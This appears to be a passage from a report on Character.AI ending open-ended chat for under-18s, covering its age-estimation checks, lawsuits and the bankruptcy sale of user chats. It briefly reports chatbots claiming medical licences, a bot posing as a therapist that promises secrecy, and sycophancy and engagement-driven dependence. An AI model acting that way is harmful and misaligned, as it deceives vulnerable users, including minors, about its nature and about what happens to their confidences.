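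The distinction makes sense, but it isn't sharp. A model still writes the story in response to what the teenager types, so the company still needs a good filter. Minors lost access to Characters that are always available and always answer. Besides the stories, they kept a feed of short AI-generated videos, which TIME compared to TikTok's and which may create habits of its own.

The company also promised to set up and fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. A lab that relies on one company for funding has limited independence, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy within a year.

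### How the company estimates age

Until then, the company had relied on the age that users gave at sign-up. It now added age assurance for new and existing users. techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report in The Verge, and PiunikaWeb (2025) describe the procedure:

1. The company's own model estimates whether a user is an adult from the kinds of Characters the user chats with, other activity on the service, login information and data from third parties.
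2. A user whom the model classifies as an adult carries on as before. The service moves anyone it classifies as a minor to the teen version immediately.
3. A user who disputes the result can send a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks ages and identities.
4. If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, Persona asks for a government ID. It deletes the document after a week, and Character.AI never has access to it.

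The first step depends on correlations. If most people who talk to a certain Character are under 18, a new user who chooses that Character is more likely to be under 18 too. But adults and minors share some tastes, so a 28-year-old who role-plays with video game characters might get the same score as a 15-year-old, and a 15-year-old who mostly practises Spanish might be mistaken for an adult.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 users say they are adults but 500 are minors. A model that correctly identifies 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would move 400 minors and 475 adults to the teen version. The other 100 minors would stay on the adult service.

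Those 475 adults lose open-ended chat until they give a selfie, or perhaps a passport, to a company they may never have heard of. That is annoying and reduces their privacy, but they can fix it. The 100 minors keep unlimited chat with the adult model and the adult filter, which the policy was meant to prevent. No later step corrects this mistake, because a 15-year-old who has passed as an adult has no reason to complain.

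Adults complained about being flagged as minors. In response, Anand told Reddit users that the company was working with Google to reduce these errors by using the age checks built into Google accounts, PiunikaWeb reported. The company does not seem to have published how often it mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults. Garcia called its solution "meaningless without transparency" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

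The age checks also lagged behind the ban. The company introduced them country by country, starting with the United States. On 25 November, the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb found users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand, and even some American adults, who had not seen them. Outside the US, the ban presumably still depended on teenagers having given their real age.

No outside group seems to have published a test of whether minors could still chat after that date. A tester could fairly easily open accounts with adult birth dates, use them as young teenagers would, and count how many the model flags. Meta contractors reportedly used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on Character.AI, ChatGPT and Gemini (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*), but that tests how a chatbot replies to a teenager, not whether Character.AI can spot one who claims to be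 25.

In *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, from spring 2026, Anand said that the company had "entirely shut down chatbots for under-18" and that users had to be "age-verified" to chat. Under the procedure announced in October 2025, however, adults whom the model correctly classified did not have to verify their age. Anand also argued that Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first to check users' ages, which would move much of the burden away from Character.AI.

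### The dispute over motive

Anand told TIME in November 2025 that the timing of the ban was unrelated to the lawsuits. He stressed that Garcia's case predated his time as chief executive, although he was apparently already advising the board when she filed it. One reason he gave for the ban was new research suggesting that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy or were poorly understood. He pointed to work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

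Some evidence supports his account. The company was already moving toward entertainment, and the June letter had promised more audio and video. The ban may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. In BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, another copy of the TechCrunch report, Anand says the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier restrictions. He also backed a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide. His support for the bill is consistent with sincere concern, though the law would also stop competitors from gaining the teenagers he was turning away.

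In its announcement, the company cited questions from regulators, which is the best evidence that the decision wasn't purely voluntary. Anand's denial to TIME covered only the lawsuits, so it doesn't quite contradict the announcement. Dupré noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. In August, Anand told Wired that the app's disclaimers were clear enough to stop users from mistaking a Character for an actual companion. Within three months, he had concluded that teenagers shouldn't have open-ended chats at all.

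The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested a pragmatic motive, writing that "Lawyers have entered the chat." The timing is weak evidence, because by October 2025 almost any date would have fallen shortly after a lawsuit or an inquiry. The age limit is more informative. The families' lawsuits were about minors, while the research doesn't by itself explain why the company restricted only under-18s, since sycophancy affects adults too. But it is also normal to be more careful with children when a product's long-term effects are unknown.

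Regulatory pressure clearly played a part, since the company said so. The lawsuits probably did too, because the company was deciding whether teenagers should use its product while several pending cases alleged that the product had harmed teenagers.

Two lawyers for the families disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. Matthew Bergman told Bloomberg Government that he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. Meetali Jain called the ban a good first step but said it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on chatbots. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to focus on harm to adults.

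Jain's objection seems right as far as it goes. An adult user had the same Characters on 26 November as on 24 November, and if the problem is open-ended chat itself, turning 18 doesn't remove it. Adults are entitled to take risks that children aren't, which is a reason to let them chat but doesn't show that the design is safe. Jain also told Nolan that cutting teenagers off suddenly might hurt those who had become dependent. The shrinking daily limit made the cutoff a little less sudden, but it was phased in over less than four weeks.

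Anand told TIME that he was "pretty sure" the company would lift its ban on typed chat for minors once the technology allowed better safeguards.

### How the lawsuits ended

*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) also recounts the January 2026 settlements with the families, which came before any trial. No jury decided whether weak age checks made the app a defective product, the claim Judge Conway had allowed to proceed. The public also lost its best chance to see internal documents about why the company banned minors.

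After the settlements, Character.AI still faced private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (December 2026).

Pennsylvania's lawsuit alleges that Characters engaged in the unlawful practice of medicine, a problem that a ban on minors can't solve. The company declined to comment on the case, but in a statement printed with the spring 2026 interview it stressed that users create these Characters, that they are fictional, and that disclaimers warn people not to rely on them for professional advice. This defence is weak because a Character's claim to hold a medical licence comes from the company's own model and contradicts the disclaimer on the same screen.

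The company outlined more safety measures in early 2026. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, lists help finding mental health resources for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users.

### Minors' data in the bankruptcy sale

After ending open-ended chat for teenagers, Character.AI still held their past conversations, and these were among the assets it could sell when it filed for Chapter 11. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains that such data is attractive because long, emotionally candid conversations are good material for training chatbots to sound human and keep people engaged.

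The records cover more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). They link each chat to a profile and an IP address, and include risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some of the chats are about self-harm or eating disorders. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist and promising a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

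At first, the states had little success attaching conditions to the sale. Thirty-nine of them and Washington, D.C., asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy, as did the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had proposed for handling the data.

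On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They objected that a buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats. They were also suspicious of the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs, which was formed one day before Character.AI chose its offer to open the auction. Dupré reported that the judge approved this opening bid of $10 million on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

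Smirks and Pangs won the auction, but the states got part of what they wanted. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company stated that the buyer would not receive any under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. Adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer so that adults can keep using the service.

This is a substantial concession, but its value depends on how the company decides who is under 18. If a 15-year-old gave an adult's date of birth and the age model failed to detect it, that child's chats will presumably go to the buyer along with those of adults. The same may be true of chats written by children who have since turned 18. Someone who confided in a Character at 16 in 2023 is now about 19, and the company has not announced that it will remove such chats.

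The sale also includes the AI models. Jones argues that the court should first establish whether the company had the right to use the data it trained them on. Withholding a teenager's account doesn't remove what a model has already learned from that teenager's chats. In 2024, the Texas families asked for models trained on improperly obtained data to be deleted, but their case ended without a ruling on that request.

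The company has also not announced what it will do with the under-18 data that stays behind, including whether it will delete the data. The states were still objecting in early December, and the court could settle some of these points when it considers the sale.
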